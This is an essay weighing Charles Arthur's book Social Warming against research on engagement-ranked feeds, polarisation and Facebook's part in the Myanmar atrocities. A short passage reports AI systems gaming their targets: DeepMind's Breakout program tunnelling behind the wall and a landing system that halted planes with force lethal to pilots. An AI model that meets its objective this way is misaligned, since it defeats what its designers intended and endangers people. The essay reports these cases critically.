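# Charles Arthur's Social Warming: how engagement-driven social media does gradual harm

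## The book's argument and its comparison with global warming

*Social Warming* (2021), by the British journalist Charles Arthur, examines the effects of social networks such as Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube on society. Arthur argues that widespread use of these services gradually makes people angrier and more divided. He calls this process social warming and compares it to the heating of the planet by burning fossil fuels. In his view, both are slow, unplanned side effects of something convenient, caused by an enormous number of acts that each do almost no harm.

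Arthur has written about science and technology for more than thirty years, and his other books include *Digital Wars* and *Cyber Wars*. He was technology editor of the Guardian from 2005 to 2014 and afterwards researched social division at Cambridge University. Oneworld published *Social Warming* in Britain on 24 June 2021 with the subtitle *The Dangerous and Polarising Effects of Social Media*. The American edition came out that August with the subtitle *How Social Media Polarises Us All*, which the British paperback of July 2022 also used.

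The book has ten numbered chapters, counting the prologue, according to the e-book library Perlego. Arthur begins with the early promise of social networks, then explains how their software chooses what people see and why outrage does well on them. A chapter on Myanmar presents what he considers the worst case. Later chapters cover polarised politics, the news media, elections and the Covid pandemic, and the book closes with regulation.

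### How Arthur arrived at the idea

In an interview with the Canadian publication The Hub, Arthur traced the idea to the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's campaign had used Facebook to target particular states, and Arthur recalled that the vote there was decided by "something like 0.1 of a percent". A small change had produced a large effect, which reminded him of the climate. Around that time he was also running polls at Cambridge, and found that the people who spent the most time online held the most radical political positions.

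Neither observation proves much. The official margins were wider than he remembered, about 0.2 percentage points in Michigan and between 0.7 and 0.8 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. More importantly, the winner of each of those states takes all its electoral votes, so in a close election even small influences, such as the weather or the candidates' travel plans, can change the outcome. We can't infer from a narrow result how many minds Facebook changed. The polling shows only a correlation, and people with radical views may have more reason to be online.

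Arthur set out the idea in 2018 in *How smartphones and social networks are heating up the world*, an essay for the New European newspaper. He described social warming as what happens when people who used to live apart, and rarely encountered each other's opinions, "are mashed together, and given little escape". Smartphones make this contact almost constant. Arthur cited a 2016 finding that heavy users touched their phones more than 5,000 times a day, and recalled that in 2009 hardly anybody could repost something while standing on a railway platform. He wrote that phones and networks add interaction to society just as extra carbon dioxide adds energy to the atmosphere.

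The second ingredient in the essay is money. The networks depend on advertising revenue, so they need to hold people's attention, and outrage holds it well. Arthur called this advertising model "social warming's original sin". The companies track their success through engagement, which is any user activity a platform can measure, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments and shares.

In the book's prologue, Arthur turns these ideas into a three-part definition of social warming: smartphones and social networks become ubiquitous, the platforms learn to amplify whatever holds attention, and nobody restrains the amplification. Amplification is the extra reach a post, group or account gets because the software promotes it.

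Arthur says that social warming needs all three, and he gave The Hub examples that help to explain why. Myanmar had ethnic hatreds long before it had smartphones, but in his telling they spiralled only once phones and Facebook arrived together. Quora, a website where people answer each other's questions, is open to anyone with a phone, yet he sees none of this behaviour there, because its owners did not design it to hold people's attention with outrageous content. He also thinks a medium-sized network will do little harm if its owners find and deal with posts that break the rules. He accepts that a small network can be vicious when nobody moderates it, and names Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harassed people for years. Kiwi Farms did serious harm without being ubiquitous, but the harm fell on chosen victims, whereas social warming is supposed to be a change in the temper of a whole society.

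### The comparison, term by term

Arthur compares a single post to a single car journey. Drivers tell themselves that they are only going to the supermarket, he told The Hub, but the journeys add up, and so does each bit of aggravation that someone feels or causes with a random tweet. *Required Reading* (2021), a review on the Status-Q blog, treats this as the heart of the analogy, on the grounds that no "one single massive event" causes climate change and that the mechanisms of social networks look mostly harmless in each individual exchange.

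In his 2018 essay, Arthur compared Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook to two engine builders, the railway pioneer George Stephenson and Nikolaus Otto, who developed the petrol engine. He wrote that all three wanted to make life better, and that Stephenson and Otto would have been puzzled by the idea that their machines might alter the climate. The comparison fits the early days of the networks better than it fits a company that has had years of warnings. Arthur opened the same essay with a United Nations report that named Facebook in connection with the killings in Myanmar.

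Global warming and social warming also both involve profit without liability. Economists call this an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. An oil company, for example, profits from selling petrol while other people suffer the resulting floods. Arthur complains that social networks earn money from advertising, as newspapers and broadcasters do, without carrying the same responsibility for what the adverts contain. The externality he has in mind is mostly ill temper. He describes people becoming "more and more annoyed with things" and politicians moving to the extremes because extreme remarks win followers.

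Arthur claims that social media also harms people who have never opened an account, just as climate change harms people who have never owned a car. One of his examples is the Brexit referendum, in which campaigners reached many voters through Facebook and the result bound people who did not vote. This is a poor example, since any referendum binds nonvoters. Ethiopia is a better example because, although very few Ethiopians were online, those few passed on what they read to everyone they knew, which is why politicians fought over the networks.

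Arthur cites a survey by the British think tank Doteveryone to show that individual benefits can come with shared harm. He reports that 80 percent of people said the internet had improved their own lives, while 58 percent said its effect on society was positive. (Doteveryone's own summary gives 81 percent, for "people like me".) The gap is real but supports him only weakly, because the question covered the whole internet, including online shopping and video calls, and 58 percent is still a majority. The most frequent users were also more likely than light users to rate its effect on society as positive, by 67 percent to 55. Over two years, the share who said the internet had made life "a lot better" for people like them fell from 50 to 38 percent, while opinions of its effect on society hardly changed.

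British opinion of the internet has worsened since. The communications regulator Ofcom reported in *From apps to AI search* (2025) that 33 percent of adults thought the internet was good for society, down from 40 percent a year earlier, and that 65 percent thought its personal benefits outweighed the risks, down from 71 percent two years earlier. Ofcom and Doteveryone worded their questions differently, so the 33 percent is not directly comparable with Doteveryone's 58 percent. But adults are still more likely to see a benefit for themselves than for society.

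Better evidence of an externality comes from economists who measured it in dollars. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) used real payments to study more than 1,000 American college students. To give up an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, students wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But when asked about a deal in which all the participating students at their university would leave together, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for it. On average, students would have paid $24 for a joint exit from TikTok and $6 for one from Instagram.

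Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a person gets from using a free service when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what the same person gets from staying off it. The usual measure of a product's value is the difference, *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*). If staying off is miserable because everyone else is on, *u*(0, *X*) is negative, and subtracting it makes the product look better than it is. The proper comparison is with a world where nobody has the product. The economists set the value of that world at zero, which leaves *u*(1, *X*) alone. For many of the students this number was below zero, but they kept using the service because being the only one without it would have been worse.

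So social media measurably harms non-users, and the harm has the structure Arthur describes, in which each person's sensible choice adds to a result that many of them dislike. However, the students were volunteers, and about half of those who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. The harm also differs from Arthur's because it doesn't involve hostility. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

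### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate scientists have an agreed measure of warming, and they can use physics to calculate roughly how much of it a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. Arthur often speaks of "social temperature", but there is no agreed way to measure it and no known rate at which posts turn into anger. Every tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect, but most posts go unnoticed, many are kind, and a few enrage millions. His claim that they "just add up" is an assumption. The lack of a measure weakens his argument, because without one nobody can show that the social temperature has risen, let alone how much of the rise is due to social networks. Arthur admitted to The Hub that it is hard to say what society would look like had Facebook never existed.

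The closest equivalent to a thermometer for social warming is a survey question that political scientists call a feeling thermometer. It asks people how warmly or coldly they feel towards, say, Democrats and Republicans. The difference between the two scores measures affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust of people because they support the other side. Researchers also use "polarisation" for other things. *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (Complexity Science Hub, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which Stefan Thurner and two co-authors counted how many Americans gave consistently liberal or consistently conservative answers. The liberal share rose from 14 to 31 percent between 1999 and 2017, and the conservative share from 6 to 16 percent. People can hold consistent opinions without disliking the other side, so the two kinds of polarisation need not rise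 together.

In another part of his analogy, Arthur told The Hub that social change might resemble ice turning to water, where a small rise in temperature brings a dramatic change of state. Thurner and colleagues at the Complexity Science Hub built a mathematical model that behaves this way. In the model, a society splits suddenly into hostile groups once the average number of close friends passes a threshold between three and four. In their surveys, that average rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024.

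This would be striking confirmation if it held up, but the friendship figures are in dispute. Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst (2026) replied in the same journal with *More social interactions, more polarization*, a letter subtitled "The evidence is not there", and a researcher told Science in Poland that sociologists have questioned whether close friendships increased. Even if they did, the model would support Arthur's 2018 argument more than his 2021 one, because in the model the division comes from contact between people, without any ranking software. If contact alone can divide a society, restraining amplification will not reverse the division.

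The two problems also differ in how quickly their causes can be removed. Part of the carbon dioxide that a car emits today will still be warming the planet centuries from now, whereas a company can change its ranking rule in a day. That may make social warming easier to fix, but an experiment on X suggests that some effects of an algorithm can last after it is switched off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first; 4,965 people completed the study. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 of a standard deviation. Users who moved the other way did not shift back. This seems to be partly because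 the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

A rule can be removed in a day while some of its effects remain, although the evidence for this covers weeks, not the centuries over which global warming persists. Gauthier and colleagues also found no significant effect in either direction on the feeling thermometers, the measure closest to what Arthur means by warming. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, reasonably notes that deep political identities may take far longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. If the warming is as slow as Arthur believes, short experiments will miss it, so their null results neither refute nor support his claim.

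Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, made the simpler objection that warmth is usually a good thing, as in a warm welcome or a warm friendship. The feeling thermometer also uses high scores for liking, so the hostility Arthur describes would appear on it as cooling. The title is therefore an odd one for a book about growing hostility, but the objection applies only to the title.

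The largest difference is that a handful of companies decide how ranking works, while greenhouse gases come from cars, boilers, farms and factories in every country. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, also compares the harm done by these platforms to climate change in *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, and adds that "only about 1,000 people need to change what they're doing". Ofcom found that services owned by two companies, Alphabet and Meta, take up more than half the time people in Britain spend online.

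None of this casts doubt on the harm, and it should make a remedy easier, but it does change who is to blame. A litre of petrol gives off the same carbon dioxide whoever sells it, whereas an angry post may reach ten people or ten million depending on a decision made at the company. The person who posts is therefore not much like the driver on the way to the supermarket, and Arthur's remark that "everyone is in effect contributing" puts too little blame on the companies. He was harder on them in 2018, when he wrote that the makers of the technology had "no incentive at all to move away" from it, because it was making them rich.

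## How ranking for engagement amplifies outrage and division

Most large networks use engagement-based ranking, in which software predicts how much a given user will engage with each post and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top of the feed. Arthur describes the result as a loop. Outrage holds the attention that the companies sell to advertisers, so the software gives outrageous posts more reach. Users and politicians notice that these posts do well and write more of them, which creates more outrageous posts for the software to promote.

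### How the loop works

A simple ranking rule multiplies the predicted chance of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a company counts one comment as five likes. If the software predicts that 10 percent of users will like a holiday photograph and 1 percent will comment on it, the photograph scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. If it predicts that 4 percent will like a political insult and 4 percent will comment on it, the insult scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.24. The insult ranks higher even though fewer users are expected to like it, and its score is the same whether the comments are friendly or angry.

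Arthur stresses that nobody programmed the software to look for outrage. "There's no intentionality in that sense, it's an accident", he told The Hub. The software registers only that people who see certain posts stay longer. He traces people's reaction to outrage back to prehistory, when outrage warned a tribe that one of its members was breaking the rules, and expulsion could mean starvation. This may be true, but the loop works as long as people react to outrage now, whatever the reason.

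Arthur also describes the WELL, an online forum founded in California in 1985, where a persistent troublemaker increased revenue. Members paid for the time they spent connected, so they paid more when they stayed to argue. The WELL had no ranking software and didn't depend on advertising. This fits awkwardly with Arthur's description of advertising as the original sin, since any business that charges users for their time can profit when they argue.

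Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people learn to write what spreads. In simulations reported in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023), people generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could see how many people liked their posts but not how many disliked them. Twitter data and several online experiments supported the main assumptions behind the simulations. When only likes are visible, a hypothetical post that pleases 100 people and disgusts 200 looks better to its author than one that pleases 80 and offends nobody.

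The same asymmetry would reward what Arthur calls a scissor statement, a sentence that splits its readers into two camps with no middle position. He took the term from a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a computer program generates such sentences. Arthur calls scissor statements "rocket fuel for social networks" and gives "trans women are women" and "critical race theory" as examples. The second is a phrase rather than a statement, and Arthur says that people have strong feelings about it without knowing what it means. People seem to use it to show which side they are on, which suggests that the division existed before the phrase.

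### Badly chosen targets

Arthur blames the target a company gives its software. He listed several examples in the book and returned to them in an August 2022 newsletter post, *The approaching tsunami of addictive AI-created content will overwhelm us*. One is a program the AI company DeepMind trained to play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Given only the screen and the score, the program learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it.

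Another example is a pair of book-pricing programs on Amazon. In 2011, one seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times a rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, until a textbook about flies cost more than $23 million. Neither program checked whether anyone would pay that much. Arthur's third example is a system that evolved by trial and error in a simulator to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. It stopped them, but with a force that would have killed the pilots.

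The last example is YouTube, which set its software to maximise the time people spent watching. Arthur says the company then discovered that this was radicalising some viewers.

Listing these cases together makes them look more alike than they are. DeepMind set its program a good target, and the program met it in a way its makers hadn't expected. The failures of the pricing programs and the landing system were obvious to anyone who looked at the price or thought about the pilot. The harm Arthur attributes to YouTube is much harder to observe, and Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of its algorithm have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a feed shows people more and more of one point of view. A filter bubble is not the same as radicalisation, but there is less evidence for the YouTube example than for the others, even though it needs better evidence.

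Facebook's own staff produced some of the strongest evidence for Arthur's argument. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports on a 2016 internal presentation that found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came from two features that suggest groups to users. The figure is direct evidence of amplification, though it doesn't account for people who would have found the groups anyway, and it concerns suggested groups, not the order of posts in a feed.

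Horwitz and Seetharaman also described how Facebook's measures of engagement favoured its most active users. Someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than someone who reacted to 15, and the hyperactive accounts were far more partisan on average. Engineers proposed reducing the reach of posts that these accounts favoured. Mark Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80 percent. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and strengthened its policies. But a 2018 slide contained a warning that the algorithms, if left unchecked, would feed users more and more divisive content, so executives could no longer call the result an accident.

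In the same 2022 post, Arthur extended the argument to AI-generated content. He predicted that companies would connect text generators such as GPT-3 and image generators such as Midjourney to systems that select whatever people find compelling. The loop would then no longer depend on people learning what spreads. He was right about the volume. *The AI Slop Problem* (2026) describes AI-generated content as "increasingly flooding social media", and reports that Zuckerberg welcomes it as a third phase of social media, after content from friends and family and then from professional creators.

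Arthur was less sure how this would affect social warming. He thought it might speed up polarisation, or it might leave each person in a separate world with just enough annoyance to hold their attention. Endless pleasant videos would meet the companies' target for engagement as well as insults would.

### Does outrage spread further?

The best-known measurement comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted the words in each that were both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. The increase was 19 percent for gun control, 17 percent for same-sex marriage and 24 percent for climate change. The effect multiplies, so a tweet with three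 such words would be expected to get about 1.7 times (1.2³) as many retweets as one with none.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) reports a similar effect, of 10 to 17 percent per word, in more than 800,000 Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets. Both results are correlations, so adding "hate" to a dull tweet won't necessarily increase engagement by a fifth.

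Brady's result is also about moral emotion in general, rather than outrage alone. Tweets about same-sex marriage got many more retweets when they used positive moral-emotional words and fewer when they used negative ones, because most people were celebrating. Anger was associated with more retweets on climate change and fewer on same-sex marriage. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional language spread better among people on the tweeter's own political side than among people on the other side. So the tweets that spread well expressed a group's moral feelings, whether fury or joy, and they spread because people chose to pass them on. This supports Arthur's view of human nature, but it doesn't show what ranking software adds.

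### The argument from scale

Arthur argues that trouble grows faster than the number of users. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs. For example, 100 users make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. When Arthur made this point to The Hub, he said interactions would go from 1,000 to 4,000, which has the right ratio but the wrong totals. He also called the growth geometric, but it is quadratic, which is much slower. Geometric growth would multiply the number of pairs by a fixed factor with each new user.

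A network of 250 million people, about the size of Twitter when Arthur spoke, has some 31 quadrillion possible pairs of users, but hardly any of those pairs interact. If each user interacted with 100 others, there would be 12.5 billion active pairs, and doubling the number of users would only double that figure. The number of posts to check and the advertising revenue available to pay for checking them would also roughly double. The number of possible pairs therefore doesn't prove that large networks are impossible to moderate, though Arthur uses it as proof when he proposes a cap on their size.

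The argument makes more sense as one about which people can find each other. Arthur imagines people in Tonga, Canada and Estonia joining forces to harass someone in Brazil. A larger network allows such groups to form, and they become likely when software recommends strangers to each other.

### Testing the effect on polarisation

Arthur's evidence that this polarises people was the correlation in his Cambridge polling, which other surveys don't reliably find. NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that 26 percent of people who get their political news mainly from social media held extreme left-wing or right-wing views, compared with 32 percent of those who rely on other media. The social media group was also less interested in politics, which may explain the difference.

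More in Common's *Social Cohesion* (2026) also supports Arthur's argument. It reports that Britons who get their news through social media are significantly more tolerant of political violence. However, younger people are also more tolerant of it and use social media more, so age may explain part of the link.

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on several during the 2020 US election, and the first results appeared in July 2023. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. It involved more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Others removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020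 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that the changes altered what people saw and how much they engaged, but three months of them did not notably affect political attitudes.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the results in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), where he wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Iyer and Schroeder objected in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Role in the Election* (2023) that some people were treating the results as an acquittal. Critics quoted by University College Dublin added that platforms don't have to announce changes to their algorithms and so could improve them while researchers are watching.

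The most useful objection to the experiments is that they could have missed an effect large enough to explain all the growth in polarisation. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of the feed changes on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, and the growth of affective polarisation across the United States at 1.1. If ranked feeds had caused all of that growth at a steady rate over ten years, three months of ranking would account for 1.1 ÷ 40, or about 0.03. The Institute concludes that the experiments were too small to test the theory, although it sees other reasons to doubt the theory.

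In February 2023, researchers independent of Twitter showed 806 American users the first ten tweets from its algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, in random order, and asked about each one. Among political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38 percent. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, and said they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This is good evidence that the ranking amplified hostility, but the researchers asked about each tweet straight after users had read it, so we don't know whether the feeling lasted.

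Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effect of hostile posts over a longer period. Their study, published in *Science* in 2025, followed 1,256 X users for ten days, leaving their feeds unchanged for the first three. A browser extension then used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them down some people's feeds or added more of them to others'. On a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer, people who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the national trend.

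However, they found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though both did better than non-political posts. If that is generally true, ranking for engagement would promote politics without favoring hostile posts, and the loop would be weaker than Arthur believes. The Twitter audit found otherwise a year earlier, so the question remains open.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, they compared the platforms' usual rankings with five alternatives, which included moving constructive posts up and insults down, and adding news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between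 feelings for the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so a calmer feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

These two experiments show that a feed designed to reduce hostility can do so, but not that ranking for engagement increased it, because the alternative feeds might calm people down even if the usual ranking did no harm. The Meta experiments and the seven-week study of X by Gauthier and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the usual ranking with a chronological feed, and found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

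A laboratory-style experiment gives Arthur's argument more support. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026), researchers asked 500 Americans to vote on 72 short posts, then used the votes to build three-post feeds for another 1,000. Of the five rankings they compared, personalised engagement ranking left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, although people rated its posts as more insightful. But this ranking selected posts that a reader's own political side had approved, so the experiment mainly tested one-sided feeds. It also measured disagreement over six topics, not dislike of opponents.

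### Why feed experiments can't settle the question

Arthur's claim is about a whole society, while the experiments on real platforms change the feeds of a few thousand people within it. Let *h*(*r*, *R*) be the hostility of a person whose own feed is ranked (*r* = 1) or chronological (*r* = 0) when a share *R* of other people have ranked feeds. Social warming is the difference between a society where everyone has a ranked feed and one where nobody does, which splits into two parts:

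*h*(1, 1) − *h*(0, 0) = [*h*(1, 1) − *h*(0, 1)] + [*h*(0, 1) − *h*(0, 0)]

An experiment that compares ranked with chronological feeds estimates *h*(1, 1) − *h*(0, 1), the effect of a person's own feed while nearly everyone else's stays ranked. The rest of ranking's effect, *h*(0, 1) − *h*(0, 0), is the effect of other people's ranked feeds on someone who doesn't have one. This second effect cancels out of the comparison because both groups live in the same society. Someone with a chronological feed still votes for politicians who have learned what gets attention and reads posts that people wrote to do well in the ranking.

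Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate such second-order effects. They expect these effects to make a better algorithm more effective, since less polarised users share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new incentives. William Brady, whose more recent work includes a two-month feed experiment on the network Bluesky, drew a similar distinction when he told Northwestern University (2026) that engagement-based ranking "shapes the informational environment more reliably than it shapes individual actions".

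This is a fair defence of Arthur, but it also makes his claim hard to refute. He can count a feed experiment that finds more hostility as support, and if one finds none, he can reply that it was too short or that the damage lies in the part it couldn't measure. If neither result would count against his theory, such an experiment can't support it.

National trends can't show whether ranking for engagement causes division. University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards* reports that division over political issues has grown by 64 percent since 1988, with almost all of the increase after 2008. That timing fits Arthur's argument, but it also fits anything else that changed after 2008, including the financial crisis. Dislike of the other party, which is closer to what he means by warming, has been rising for about four decades, starting long before Facebook. A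 better test would change the feeds of everyone in randomly chosen towns and track all residents for years, including those who never open the apps.

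## Myanmar and the claim that Facebook drove violence

Arthur thinks Myanmar, also known as Burma, came close to being an experiment on Facebook's effects, though there was no identical country without Facebook to compare it with. Myanmar had old hostilities between ethnic groups and almost no internet, and then within a few years millions of people had smartphones and Facebook. In his 2018 essay, Arthur called Myanmar and India "ideal laboratories" for investigating social warming, and Myanmar became the worst case in his book.

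Most people in Myanmar are Buddhist, while the Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in the west. In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts, the army began what it called clearance operations in the north of the state. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the International Court of Justice's judgment of November 2026, gives a death toll of at least 10,000. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh that year.

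### Cheap phones and free Facebook

Myanmar's military rulers kept phones scarce by controlling the price of SIM cards. A card cost about $2,000 in 2009, $250 in 2012 and $1.50 in 2014, according to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part I* (2023). Arthur told The Hub that smartphones arrived suddenly in 2010, but few people could have afforded a SIM card for another three or four years.

In *Facebooking in Myanmar*, Kyaw (2019) reports 500,000 internet users in 2011 and 21 million in January 2019, or 39 percent of the population. Figures for phones are less certain. Some estimates put ownership above 80 percent by 2016, whereas Arthur says half the population had a smartphone with a data plan by January 2017. The higher estimates may partly reflect people with several SIM cards. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018) reports more than 50 million mobile connections, nearly one per inhabitant,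 all held by half the population.

Zero-rating, in which a mobile carrier does not charge for the data used by a particular service, then made Facebook cheaper than the rest of the internet. In June 2016 Facebook and the state-owned carrier MPT launched Free Basics, which let subscribers use a simple version of Facebook and a few other sites without data charges. Users could read a false headline on Facebook for free but usually had to pay for data to check it elsewhere.

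Zero-rating can't be the only reason people took Facebook for the internet, because Kyaw reports that about 80 percent of Myanmar's few internet users were already on it in 2011. Whitten-Woodring, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Poison If You Don't Know How to Use It*, report that just over 30 percent of people had internet access in 2018, and that 40 percent of those named Facebook as their main source of news. Facebook was therefore the main news source for about one person in eight, though many others would have heard the same stories from friends and relatives.

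Facebook had almost nobody who could read what these new users wrote. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 spoke Burmese. By mid-2018 there were about 60, for some 18 million users. Software could not make up for the shortage, and Facebook's translation tool turned a Burmese post that called for killing Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow.

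A riot in Mandalay in July 2014 showed that a rumour could spread on Facebook faster than the company could respond. After a false story circulated on the site that Muslim teashop owners had raped a Buddhist employee, mobs took to the streets and two men died. Officials struggled to reach anyone at Facebook, so the government blocked the site, and the violence subsided. However, the government had also imposed a curfew, which may have stopped the violence instead.

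*Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), by the civil society project myanmarinternet.info, describes later rumours that Muslims were preparing for an all-out "jihad". It says the project's members had worried about social media from very early on. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that similar hate speech is surging in other Southeast Asian countries where Rohingya refugees live, and that social media companies have cut back their moderation.

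### What the UN mission concluded

In 2018 a UN fact-finding mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in Myanmar, where most users thought of it as the internet. The mission also called the company's response slow and ineffective. Later that year, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

The mission's finding was narrower than many retellings of it. The mission described Facebook as an instrument that people used, and did not estimate how much of the violence would have happened without it. It called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar. The mission found enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior generals for genocide, but left the decision to a court. Arthur overstated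 this when he told The Hub that the UN had "classed" the events as showing genocidal intent.

Accounts of the violence in Myanmar often merge three possible causes: people gained a mass medium, the army and its nationalist allies filled it with propaganda, and Facebook's ranking may have spread that propaganda further. Arthur's theory depends on the ranking having mattered, since governments have spread hatred through newspapers and radio without any such ranking.

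Most of the evidence that Facebook mattered as a mass medium concerns its reach. In *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* (2023), Kissane notes that calls for violence also spread through speeches, Buddhist temples, YouTube and anonymous Bluetooth messages in cafés, but that Facebook was on every phone. BuzzFeed News' *This Is What Happens When Millions Of People Suddenly Get The Internet* reports that fake articles about hordes of Muslims attacking Buddhist sites correlated with anti-Muslim protests and attacks. The influence may run both ways, since violence gives people more to post about. The analyst Raymond Serrato found that activity in anti-Rohingya groups on Facebook rose by 200 percent as the crisis unfolded.

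### The army's secret network

The evidence for deliberate propaganda is much stronger. In 2024 the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar published an analysis of 43 Facebook pages that it linked to the military. Some of them appeared to be about celebrities or popular culture. The investigators connected the pages through shared administrators and internet addresses. They found more than 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017 that contained hate speech. Identical posts sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes.

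The Gambia used this analysis in the genocide case it brought against Myanmar in 2019, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect explains in *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers also cited a Facebook video from August 2017 in which a soldier encouraged violence against the Rohingya, according to UN News' *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026).

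On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide (Trapp, 2026, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*). The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain them. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair (AFP, 2026, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*). The ruling cannot be appealed, but the court cannot enforce its orders, which include safe return for refugees, reparations and the prosecution of suspects.

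The judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has a section headed "Facebook military network". Staschen (2026), in a Mastodon post, quotes the court's conclusion that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through this network. The judges treated hate speech as part of the evidence of genocidal intent. deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, quotes their finding that Myanmar had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat". But the judges held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

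The court found that the army used Facebook to spread hatred. It didn't decide what Facebook's ranking contributed, because it hears cases between states and Meta was not a party. The finding also makes Myanmar an awkward example of social warming, which is supposed to be an unplanned side effect of many small acts. A covert network run by an army is planned, and a small number of people are responsible for it.

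### Did ranking make it worse?

Amnesty International argues that Facebook drove violence in Myanmar. Its report *Myanmar: The social atrocity* (2022) concluded that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya. This contradicts Meta's account, as described in PBS News's *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), that it was a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that it failed to moderate well enough.

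Amnesty's most specific evidence is an internal Meta document from 2020 about a video of Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for his anti-Muslim sermons. More than 70 percent of the video's views came from people who were shown it as a suggestion after another video, even though Facebook had banned Wirathu two years earlier. This is direct evidence of amplification in Myanmar, but it dates from three years after the massacres and concerns suggested videos rather than the ranking of the main feed.

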